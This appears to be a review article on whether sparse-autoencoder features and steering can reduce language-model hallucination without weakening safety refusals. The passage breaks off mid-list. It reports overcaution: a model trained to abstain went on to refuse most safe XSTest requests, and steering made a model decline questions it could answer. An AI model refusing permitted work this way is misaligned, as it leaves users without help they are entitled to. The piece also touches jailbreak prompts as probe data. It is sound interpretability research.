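# Sparse autoencoders, hallucination and refusal: can a language model be made more truthful without weakening its safety refusals?

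## Background: hallucination, two kinds of refusal, and sparse autoencoders

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such models make up facts, which researchers call hallucination, and they help with harmful requests unless further training teaches them to refuse. Researchers have mostly tried to correct these two faults separately. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) argue that changing a model so that it makes up fewer facts also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. This claim is hard to judge because "hallucination" and "refusal" each refer to more than one kind of behavior.

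### Hallucination and confabulation

A hallucination is a fluent model output that is false or unsupported. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation is statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays after its initial training on that text. Later training could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know". But most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

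The birthday error is a confabulation, meaning that the model invents an answer instead of saying that it does not know. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) prefers this word to "hallucination", which suggests a false perception, and uses it somewhat more broadly for fluent and confident wrong answers in general.

Hallucinations can also occur when the training text contains the right fact but the model fails to produce it, or when the text repeats a popular error that the model then reproduces. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing. It also separates factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which involve the text or instructions the user supplied.

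Mahmoud and colleagues define hallucination as false or misleading output from a model that has access to the correct facts. Read literally, this excludes the birthday case, but a footnote in the same paper lists three types of error, including fabrication where the training data held no relevant fact, right or wrong. Since the definition is unclear about such cases, it is safer to check which errors a given test contains.

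### Safety refusal and knowledge refusal

A safety refusal declines a request because answering could cause harm. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a step-by-step guide to hacking into a secure computer system and gets an apology instead. A knowledge refusal, or abstention, declines a question because the model lacks the information. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 a harmless question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, and it declined to answer.

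The two kinds of refusal can look almost the same. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote pairs of prompts that differ in little except the reason for declining. One template asks how to find a target's phone number. The right response is a knowledge refusal if the target is made up and a safety refusal if it is real and sensitive.

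The difference matters because a model can invent less by answering less. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Son and colleagues produced a milder version of this when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, to decline questions beyond its knowledge. They tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and on XSTest, which mixes safe and unsafe requests.

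| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: correct answer | 63.07% | 51.57% |
| TriviaQA: wrong answer | 19.77% | 8.74% |
| TriviaQA: refusal | 17.16% | 39.68% |
| XSTest: refusal of unsafe requests | 100% | 97% |
| XSTest: refusal of safe requests | 26.4% | 59.6% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half and refusal of unsafe requests hardly changed, so these two rows show no sign of a serious trade-off. But correct answers fell by about as many percentage points as wrong ones, and the model now refused most safe requests too. A lower hallucination rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is giving better answers or just fewer of them.

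Unmodified models tend to err in the other direction, answering when they should abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they produced the first token of a response. Averaged over models and datasets, the models leaned towards answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. The paper also cites large evaluations in which even frontier models fail to abstain reliably.

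### Activations, directions and steering

All these models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers called the activation for each token. Qwen3-1.7B, the small model that Kazei studies most closely, has 28 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers. Within a layer, several attention heads move information between tokens in parallel, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which carries the result to the next layer.

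Many researchers suspect that properties such as truthfulness correspond to directions in this space: moving the activation along a certain vector makes the property stronger or weaker. The usual way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, take the mean activation over 50 harmful prompts and subtract the mean over 50 harmless ones, following earlier work by Arditi and colleagues:

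$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Steering uses such a direction to change the model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the old activation and $\alpha$ is a coefficient that sets how hard to push. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the opposite way. Ferrando and colleagues chose coefficients between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the activation. Adding a vector that large might disturb a model whatever the vector's direction, so careful researchers repeat the experiment with random directions and check that the effect disappears.

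Researchers compare two directions by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Son and colleagues measured cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models between their knowledge-refusal and safety-refusal directions, at the layer where the two agreed best. Du and Hu compared safety refusal with a direction that separates answerable maths and code questions from impossible ones, such as division by zero, and got a mean cosine of only 0.087. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different questions and built their directions differently. But they show that claims about a single direction for declining can depend heavily on the prompts used to find it.

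### Sparse autoencoders

Averaging requires someone to choose two groups of prompts in advance. Properties are also hard to read directly from the individual numbers in an activation, which researchers call neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents far more properties than it has neurons, so the properties' directions have to overlap.

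For example, suppose a model uses two neurons to represent three properties, A, B and C, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron's value is 1 when A is present and −0.5 when either B or C is present, so it responds to all three and identifies none of them reliably. Both neurons' values together are still enough to distinguish the properties, as long as only one is present at a time.

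A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this overlap. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, with a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the input. In the form that He and colleagues give, an encoder first computes the strengths:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

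The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ hold numbers that the SAE learns. The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero, so a feature is either off or on with a positive strength. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, and $f$ sets how much of each goes into the sum. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

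$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term adds up the feature strengths, which penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. A common variant, the JumpReLU SAE, gives each feature its own threshold and penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. For Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues train dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and aim for 80 or 160 active at once.

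As a toy example, suppose the activation is $x$ = (3.1, 4, 2) and the dictionary has six features. Both bias vectors, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$, are zero, and the encoder's weights give the values in the third column.

| Feature | Direction | Value before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
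| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.3 | 0 |

Only features 3 and 4 are active. The decoder computes 2 × (0, 0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 2), which differs from the true activation by 0.1 in one coordinate. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 for the squared error plus 0.1 × 7 for the strengths, which totals 0.71. Features 1, 2 and 3 could rebuild the activation exactly, with strengths 3.1, 4 and 2, but the loss would then be 0.1 × 9.1 = 0.91. Training therefore favours the sparser description, despite its small error.

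SAE features can also be used for steering. Ferrando and colleagues point out that because the reconstruction is a sum, raising one feature's strength is the same as adding a multiple of its direction to the activation. For example, raising feature 4's strength by 1 turns (3.1, 4, 2) into (3.7, 4.8, 2).

Researchers have to label an SAE's features themselves by looking at the inputs on which each feature is active, and their labels may be wrong. The reconstruction also loses information, and how much depends on which part of the model the SAE is applied to. When He and colleagues replaced real activations with reconstructed ones, the model generally recovered less of its performance for the outputs of attention layers than for the residual stream or the MLPs. Mahmoud and colleagues train their SAE on attention activations, although at a slightly earlier point in the computation and in a different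 model.

### Benchmarks and fine-tuning

The usual test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. Its questions invite answers that many people believe and that are false. One asks how long to wait before filing a missing person report, and the true answer is that there is no need to wait. There are two common multiple-choice scores:

- MC1 offers one true answer among several false ones, and the model scores a point if it gives the true answer the highest probability.
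- MC2 allows several true answers and measures their share of the total probability. If the true answers get 0.2 and 0.1 and the only false answer gets 0.3, the score is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

Both scores compare prewritten answers, so they do not measure whether the model would decline to answer when writing freely. The questions also target popular misconceptions, so a better score does not necessarily mean that the model invents fewer facts, such as people's birthdays.

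To measure safety, Mahmoud and colleagues use two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench (about 500 prompts) and StrongREJECT (about 300). They pass each response to Llama Guard 3, a classifier that marks it safe or unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that draw an unsafe response, so a lower ASR is safer. For example, 3 unsafe responses to 500 prompts give an ASR of 0.6%. Other studies count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The two measures can disagree, because a garbled response may be harmless without being a refusal. A phrase search also counts a response that apologises and then complies as a refusal, but the classifier may well mark it unsafe.

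Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of parameters to train by freezing each original weight matrix $W$ and training two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is a small addition to it, giving $W + BA$. At rank 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable parameters instead of about 16.8 million.

A rank-one LoRA can only write along a single direction, whatever the input, so training one gives a direction for steering. Mahmoud and colleagues obtained their hallucination direction this way, by training on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. They used the SAE separately, to isolate refusal features so that subspace orthogonalization could protect them during later fine-tuning.

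## Observational evidence: which features are active when a model confabulates

Language models often write an invented birthday as fluently as one they have learned, so any difference between the two cases may be easier to find in the activations than in the text. Researchers have therefore run models on questions they can and cannot answer and compared which SAE features are active. This comparison shows which features accompany made-up answers, but not whether those features help cause them.

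### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues searched for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, with several attributes of each, such as a film's director or a city's population. They then searched the SAEs of two base models, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, in five steps:

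1. They had the model fill in each entity's attributes. They labelled the entity "known" if the model got at least two right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.
2. For every feature in every layer, they counted how often it was active on the last token of a known name, and how often on the last token of an unknown name.
3. They subtracted one share from the other to get a separation score.
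4. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and noted each feature's lowest score.
5. They kept the feature whose lowest score was highest.

For example, a feature that fires on 80 of 100 unknown names and 5 of 100 known ones scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 as an unknown-entity feature. In symbols, the score of feature $j$ on entity type $t$ is

$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}$$

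where each $f$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. The search returns the feature with the largest value of $\min_t s_{j,t}$. Swapping the two shares gives the search for a known-entity feature.

Taking the lowest score favours features that work for every type of entity. Suppose two features had these scores:

| Feature | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
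| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Feature A has the higher average, but the method selects B because A hardly separates known songs from unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text, since these respond to much more than names.

The labels are rough because a model can get an attribute right by chance for an entity it has learned nothing about, or get the tested attributes wrong for an entity it has learned a lot about. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they wanted only a reasonable separation.

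The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The best unknown-entity feature there is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men". The same search on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs that a different group trained, also found the best features in the middle layers.

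As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues took 283 songs released after the models' training data ended and counted how often each feature was active on their titles:

| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

All three models show the expected pattern. But in both Gemma models, the unknown-entity feature did not activate for nearly half of the songs, which the models should not have known. Ferrando and colleagues concede that some titles may well have appeared in older text. Even so, an inactive unknown-entity feature is poor evidence that a model knows about the entity.

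A "known" feature might also just track predictable text rather than knowledge, since the letters of a famous name are easy to predict from one another. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a large web corpus and found correlations of at most 0.067 between a feature's strength and the probability the model gave the token. They take this as evidence against this explanation.

That evidence is weaker than it looks for the known-entity feature. In Gemma 2 2B the feature fires on only 0.6% of tokens, so it can hardly correlate strongly with a quantity that varies over all tokens. If we treat the feature as simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens it fires on are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The unknown-entity feature in the same model had a correlation of zero, so predictability explains that feature less well.

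In later layers, some attention heads move facts about an entity from its name to the point where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head in Gemma 2 2B promotes the tokens "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the entity features changes both this attention and how often the chat model declines to answer, so the features probably play a causal role.

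### A feature that predicts wrong answers

Recognising a name is different from knowing the answer. A model may know plenty about a film and still be wrong about its length. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ran a separate search on chat models, this time at the end of the user's question, just before the answer starts. They removed every question that the model declined, which left correct and wrong answers. Then they compared each feature's average strength on the two groups with a t-statistic:

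$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{correct}}^2/n_{\text{correct}} + \sigma_{\text{wrong}}^2/n_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

The numerator is the difference in average strength, and the denominator measures how large a difference could easily arise by chance, given the spread $\sigma$ and the number $n$ of answers in each group. As before, they looked for features that did well on every type of entity. They left out basketball players for this model because it declined to answer almost all questions about them.

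In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2, the feature that best predicted wrong answers came from layer 13 of 18 and had an AUROC of 73.2. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) is the percentage chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gets 50 and a perfect detector gets 100. The feature therefore does better than chance, but it would rank more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

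Ferrando and colleagues call it an "unknown" feature because the ordinary text that activates it most is about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" or a man whose condition police have not disclosed. The feature could indicate that the model is unsure, or it could represent the topic of missing information, which the model might associate with obscure questions. It could also respond to difficult questions, which would be enough to predict errors because models get difficult questions wrong more often. An AUROC of 73.2 is compatible with all three explanations. Telling them apart would require comparing right and wrong answers to questions of equal difficulty, with equally familiar names.

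### Combining a hundred features

A detector can combine many features. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used 100 features from Gemma 2 9B, taken from SAEs with 131,072 features per layer. To choose which layers to use, they measured how far each answer's feature strengths at each layer lay from the average for factual answers, then compared this distance between hallucinated and factual answers. The gap was close to zero up to layer 22 and grew steeply from layer 23 to layer 35, so they kept those 13 of the model's 42 layers. They call this increase a phase transition, by analogy with physics, but the rest of the method doesn't depend on the analogy.

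Next, they ranked the features by how strongly each one favours the wrong answer. In its last step, a language model compares the activation with one vector per token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. If a feature has strength $s_i$ and direction $d_i$, its direct contribution to the error is

$$C_i = s_i\, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

where $u_{\text{wrong}}$ and $u_{\text{correct}}$ are the vectors for the wrong and the correct answer token. Suppose a feature has strength 5, and its direction has a dot product of 0.6 with the wrong token's vector and 0.2 with the correct one's. Then $C_i$ = 5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 2, so the feature raises the wrong token's logit by 2 more than the correct token's. Chen and colleagues kept the 100 features with the largest average contributions and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier,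 to predict hallucination from their strengths.

Chen and colleagues describe these features as causal, but their evidence is about detection. $C_i$ covers only the direct path from a feature to the output and leaves out what later layers do with it, and they did not change any feature to see whether the answer changed.

For training and the main test they used 1,800 question-and-answer pairs from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. Half of the answers were hallucinated, and GPT-4o and then human reviewers checked the labels. They also tested the finished detector on 4,000 answers to TriviaQA questions without retraining it. They compared it with eight other methods. The three below include the two best on each test:

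- Semantic entropy samples ten answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ.
- SAPLMA, as Chen and colleagues set it up, is a linear classifier on the raw activations of layer 35.
- HaloScope is a small neural network that takes raw activations from six layers.

| Method | AUC on HaluEval | AUC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 62.77 | 71.85 |
| SAPLMA | 79.14 | 64.33 |
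| HaloScope | 84.37 | 78.94 |
| HalluSAE | 92.86 | 80.44 |

HalluSAE scored highest on both tests, but its lead over HaloScope was 8.5 points on HaluEval and only 1.5 on TriviaQA. The smaller lead is unreliable because the paper reports HalluSAE's TriviaQA score as 0.80 in the main results and 0.84 in an appendix. The comparison also doesn't isolate the SAE's contribution, because HalluSAE uses 13 layers and the linear classifier uses one. Chen and colleagues did not include a linear classifier on the raw activations of the same 13 layers, which would have been a fairer comparison.

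Four individual features are active during particular kinds of error. One, in layer 27, is most active when the model wrongly answers "1993", whatever the right year. Another, in layer 28, is active when a number is slightly off, for instance by four years. Two more, in layers 23 and 24, are active when the model names the wrong well-known person, such as Edison instead of Tesla or Rowling instead of Tolkien. Chen and colleagues picked these four from their top 50 partly because the strongest activations fell on hallucinated answers, so we should expect them to look closely tied to errors. Still, they suggest that a model may have several signals for different sorts of error instead of one hallucination direction.

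Chen and colleagues also argue that a small number of features drives hallucination, but their control experiments fit this claim less well. When they replaced the chosen features with random ones from the same layers, the detector still reached an AUC of 0.71 in one experiment and 0.76 in another on HaluEval, not far below the linear classifier's 0.79. Information about whether an answer is false therefore seems to be spread fairly widely across features, even if some carry much more than others.

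### SAE features against linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's raw activations. It is much easier to train than an SAE because it needs only labelled examples of the property it detects. An SAE learns its features without labels, and its advocates hoped that this would make them more dependable. A probe can learn accidental patterns in its training data, but a detector built from a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to do so.

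Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, tested this hope at Google DeepMind. They trained detectors to recognise harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using harmful requests from the public dataset HarmBench and harmless ones from another, Alpaca. They added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request, and harmless prompts that ask only how many words a harmful-looking text contains. Then they tested the detectors out of distribution, on other datasets with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

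The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the original data and above 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE feature did worse even on the training data. Detectors that combined about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but lost accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

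Part of the problem is that the SAE discards information. Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations. On familiar prompts it scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations, but on unfamiliar ones it scored 0.048 lower. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. Another possibility they raise is that accidental patterns in the data may have their own features, in which case choosing a few features would not protect against them.

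The SAE did help reveal a flaw in the datasets. While inspecting the features that best separated the two datasets, Smith and colleagues noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so any detector could have scored well by detecting them. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which presumably improved the linear probe as well.

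These results concern harmful intent, not hallucination, but they matter for the trade-off claim because Mahmoud and colleagues use an SAE to isolate refusal features. If a few features don't fully capture harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, protecting a few refusal features may leave part of a model's refusal behaviour unprotected. This inference is uncertain because Smith and colleagues labelled what the user wanted, not whether the model refused, and used a different model and different SAEs.

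Other comparisons also found no consistent advantage for SAEs. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. It also found that simple methods were about as good as SAEs at finding accidental patterns in data. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, criticises most SAE studies for reporting measures like reconstruction error instead of making such comparisons, but does not rule out that future SAEs could do better.

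There is also direct evidence that SAEs can miss most of the features they are meant to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the SAEs should recover. The SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so this figure may not carry over. But it is a reason to treat "the unknown-entity feature" as a useful label for a pattern in one SAE, which may not correspond to a single component of the model.

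This is consistent with what Ferrando and colleagues found. They didn't claim that their features were the best possible detectors, and a feature can help explain a model even if a probe predicts its errors better. An SAE can also find signals that no one thought to label in advance. But for the narrower task of flagging false answers, the evidence gives little reason to prefer an SAE to a well-built probe.

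### Transfer between kinds of hallucination

Hallucination detectors trained on one set of questions can perform worse on another, which is evidence against a single hallucination signal. When moved from HaluEval to TriviaQA, HalluSAE's AUC fell by 12 points and the linear classifier's fell by 15. TriviaQA does not seem to have been the harder test, because the AUC of semantic entropy, which needs no hallucination labels for training, was 9 points higher on it. More likely, the trained detectors had learned something specific to HaluEval. Their AUC fell even though the change was mild, as both datasets consist of factual questions with short answers.

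A study of speech recognition gives a more detailed picture. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, examined Whisper, a widely used model that turns speech into text. In their study, a hallucination is a fluent transcript of audio that contains no speech. They trained linear classifiers on raw activations and on SAE features, using different collections of sounds. These are the AUCs for the larger of their two models, averaged over its layers:

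| Training sounds | Input to the classifier | AUC on WHAM! | AUC on FSD50k |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHAM! | Raw activations | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| WHAM! | SAE features | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| FSD50k | Raw activations | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| FSD50k | SAE features | 0.62 | 0.76 |

A classifier trained on WHAM! was not much better than chance on FSD50k, whether it used raw activations or SAE features. A classifier trained on FSD50k transferred fairly well to WHAM! with raw activations and less well with SAE features. When Aparin and colleagues trained on all their collections together, the two inputs did about equally well. Raw activations scored 0.77 and SAE features 0.80 in the larger model, and 0.76 and 0.74 in the smaller one. So SAE features gave no clear advantage in transfer here either. Whisper is very different from a chat model, and its errors on silence or noise may have little in common with a chat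 model's invented birthdays.

The entity features of Ferrando and colleagues carry over between players, films, cities and songs, but the selection method required this, and all four involve recalling facts about a name. TruthfulQA's question about missing persons contains no unfamiliar name, and its popular false answer probably appears many times in the training data, so there is no obvious reason for an unknown-entity feature to fire on the question. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their hallucination direction on TruthfulQA, so it may have little to do with the features that are active when a model confabulates about an unknown player.

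## Intervention evidence: what happens when these features are changed

To find out whether a feature helps cause confabulation or only accompanies it, researchers strengthen or weaken the feature while the model runs and check whether its answers change.

### Steering the entity features

Ferrando and colleagues found their known-entity and unknown-entity features in base models, then used them to steer the chat versions. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and added a multiple of one feature's direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They counted a response as a knowledge refusal if it contained a stock phrase, such as one about having no access to real-time information.

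In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for players, films, cities and songs. Strengthening the known-entity feature instead lowered the rate slightly, and in one example the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, the non-existent basketball player.

Ferrando and colleagues also edited the model's weights so that it could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction. If $d$ is that direction, as a row vector of length 1, then every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream becomes

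$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\mathsf{T}} d$$

This edit removes the part of each row that lies along $d$. For example, if $d$ = (0.6, 0.8), the row (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with $d$ and becomes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to $d$. The edited model refused much less often. So adding the direction is enough to produce refusals in this model, and many of its ordinary refusals seem to depend on it.

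Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. This kind of steering can reduce invented answers, but it does so by making the model answer fewer questions.

Because the pushes were about twice as long as the activation itself, Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random features, at the same layer and strength, for comparison. They also show what different strengths did to one question, about the birthplace of a player called Leo Barnhorst, whom Gemma 2 2B does not know:

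| Coefficient | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Born in Berlin, Germany |
| 200 | No access to real-time information |
| 400 | Could not find a player of that name |
| 500 | Describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling of the name |
| 1,100 | An instruction to associate "Leo Barnhart" with baseball |

The model starts refusing at 200, but stronger steering does not always make the refusal firmer. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, the model made up a new answer, which was false because all the players in the dataset played basketball. This is a single question, but it suggests that a feature labelled "unknown entity" can have other effects when steered this strongly.

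The effects were weaker in larger models. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar but weaker pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals and removing its direction lowered them, but strengthening the known-entity feature did not lower them. The near-total refusal in the 2-billion-parameter model is the strongest result in the paper and probably shouldn't be taken as typical.

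In a final experiment, Gemma 2 2B was asked whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature on known names made "Yes" less likely relative to "No", and strengthening the known-entity feature on unknown names had a small opposite effect. The features therefore influence what the model reports about its knowledge, though these reports are poor even without intervention.

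### How the features might work

Ferrando and colleagues propose that the entity features act on the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name. They located these heads by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model answers "Lakers" for a known player and "Warriors" for an unknown one. The researchers copy one activation from the first run into the second and measure how far the logits move towards "Lakers". If the gap between the two logits was 4 in the first run and patching brings it to 3 in the second, the activation recovers 75% of the gap.

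The patching results suggested that early heads gather the parts of a name into its last token before the later heads fetch facts from it. The researchers then steered the last token of the name and measured how much attention the later heads paid to it. For each model they compared the top known-entity and unknown-entity features with ten random features, using 100 prompts. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the entity feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction:

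| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

This mostly fits the proposal. If the attention heads stop attending to a name, fewer facts about it reach the answer, and a model without those facts may be more likely to decline. But Ferrando and colleagues measured attention and refusal in separate experiments, so they did not show that the loss of attention causes the refusal.

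Results from Gemma 2 9B give some reason to doubt that unknown-entity features promote refusal by lowering attention. The model's top unknown-entity feature hardly affected attention more than random features did, yet steering with it made the chat model decline a question about a famous player. The comparison is inexact because the attention tests used much weaker steering, and the second-best unknown-entity feature did lower attention in 9 of 10 comparisons. Even so, the top feature may also promote refusal in some other way.

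### A default of declining

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes such a route in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is related to an SAE, but its features imitate the computation that the MLPs perform, so researchers can trace how one feature raises or lowers another on a given prompt.

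When they gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model apologised and said that it could find no record of such a person. The tracing suggested an explanation in three parts:

- A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.
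- Features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. A name like Michael Jordan activates these, so the model goes on to answer "Basketball".
- Nothing about "Michael Batkin" activates the known-entity features, so the default stays on and the model declines.

Declining to answer is the default, which Anthropic called counter-intuitive, since we tend to think of a language model as answering unless told otherwise. Later training creates this default by teaching the model not to guess when it acts as the assistant.

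Lindsey and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the features in the real model. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The same account covers a hallucination that occurred without steering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. The model refused when these features were weakened substantially. A plausible reading is that the model recognised the name, which turned off the default, but lacked the information to answer correctly.

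Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not by itself make the model refuse the Jordan question, and interesting effects required changes that were large compared with the features' normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are successes.

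Both studies found that recognising a name makes a model less likely to decline, but they differ on which features have the stronger effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature had a very large effect and the known-entity feature a slight one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, strengthening the known-answer features reliably made the model invent answers in the reported cases, while strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make it refuse. The studies used different models, tools and intervention strengths, so it is hard to say why their results differ. I would not assume that a feature with the same label has the same role in another model.

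### Features that change when a model learns new facts

Those experiments mostly changed whether a model answers. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, instead tried to make wrong answers right. They started from the earlier finding that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't already know makes it hallucinate more, and they looked for SAE features that account for the damage. Their method has four steps:

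1. They sorted question-and-answer pairs by whether the base model already knew the answer, and built seven training sets of equal size with 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% unknown facts.
2. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on each set, for several lengths of time, and recorded the SAE features at the middle layer.
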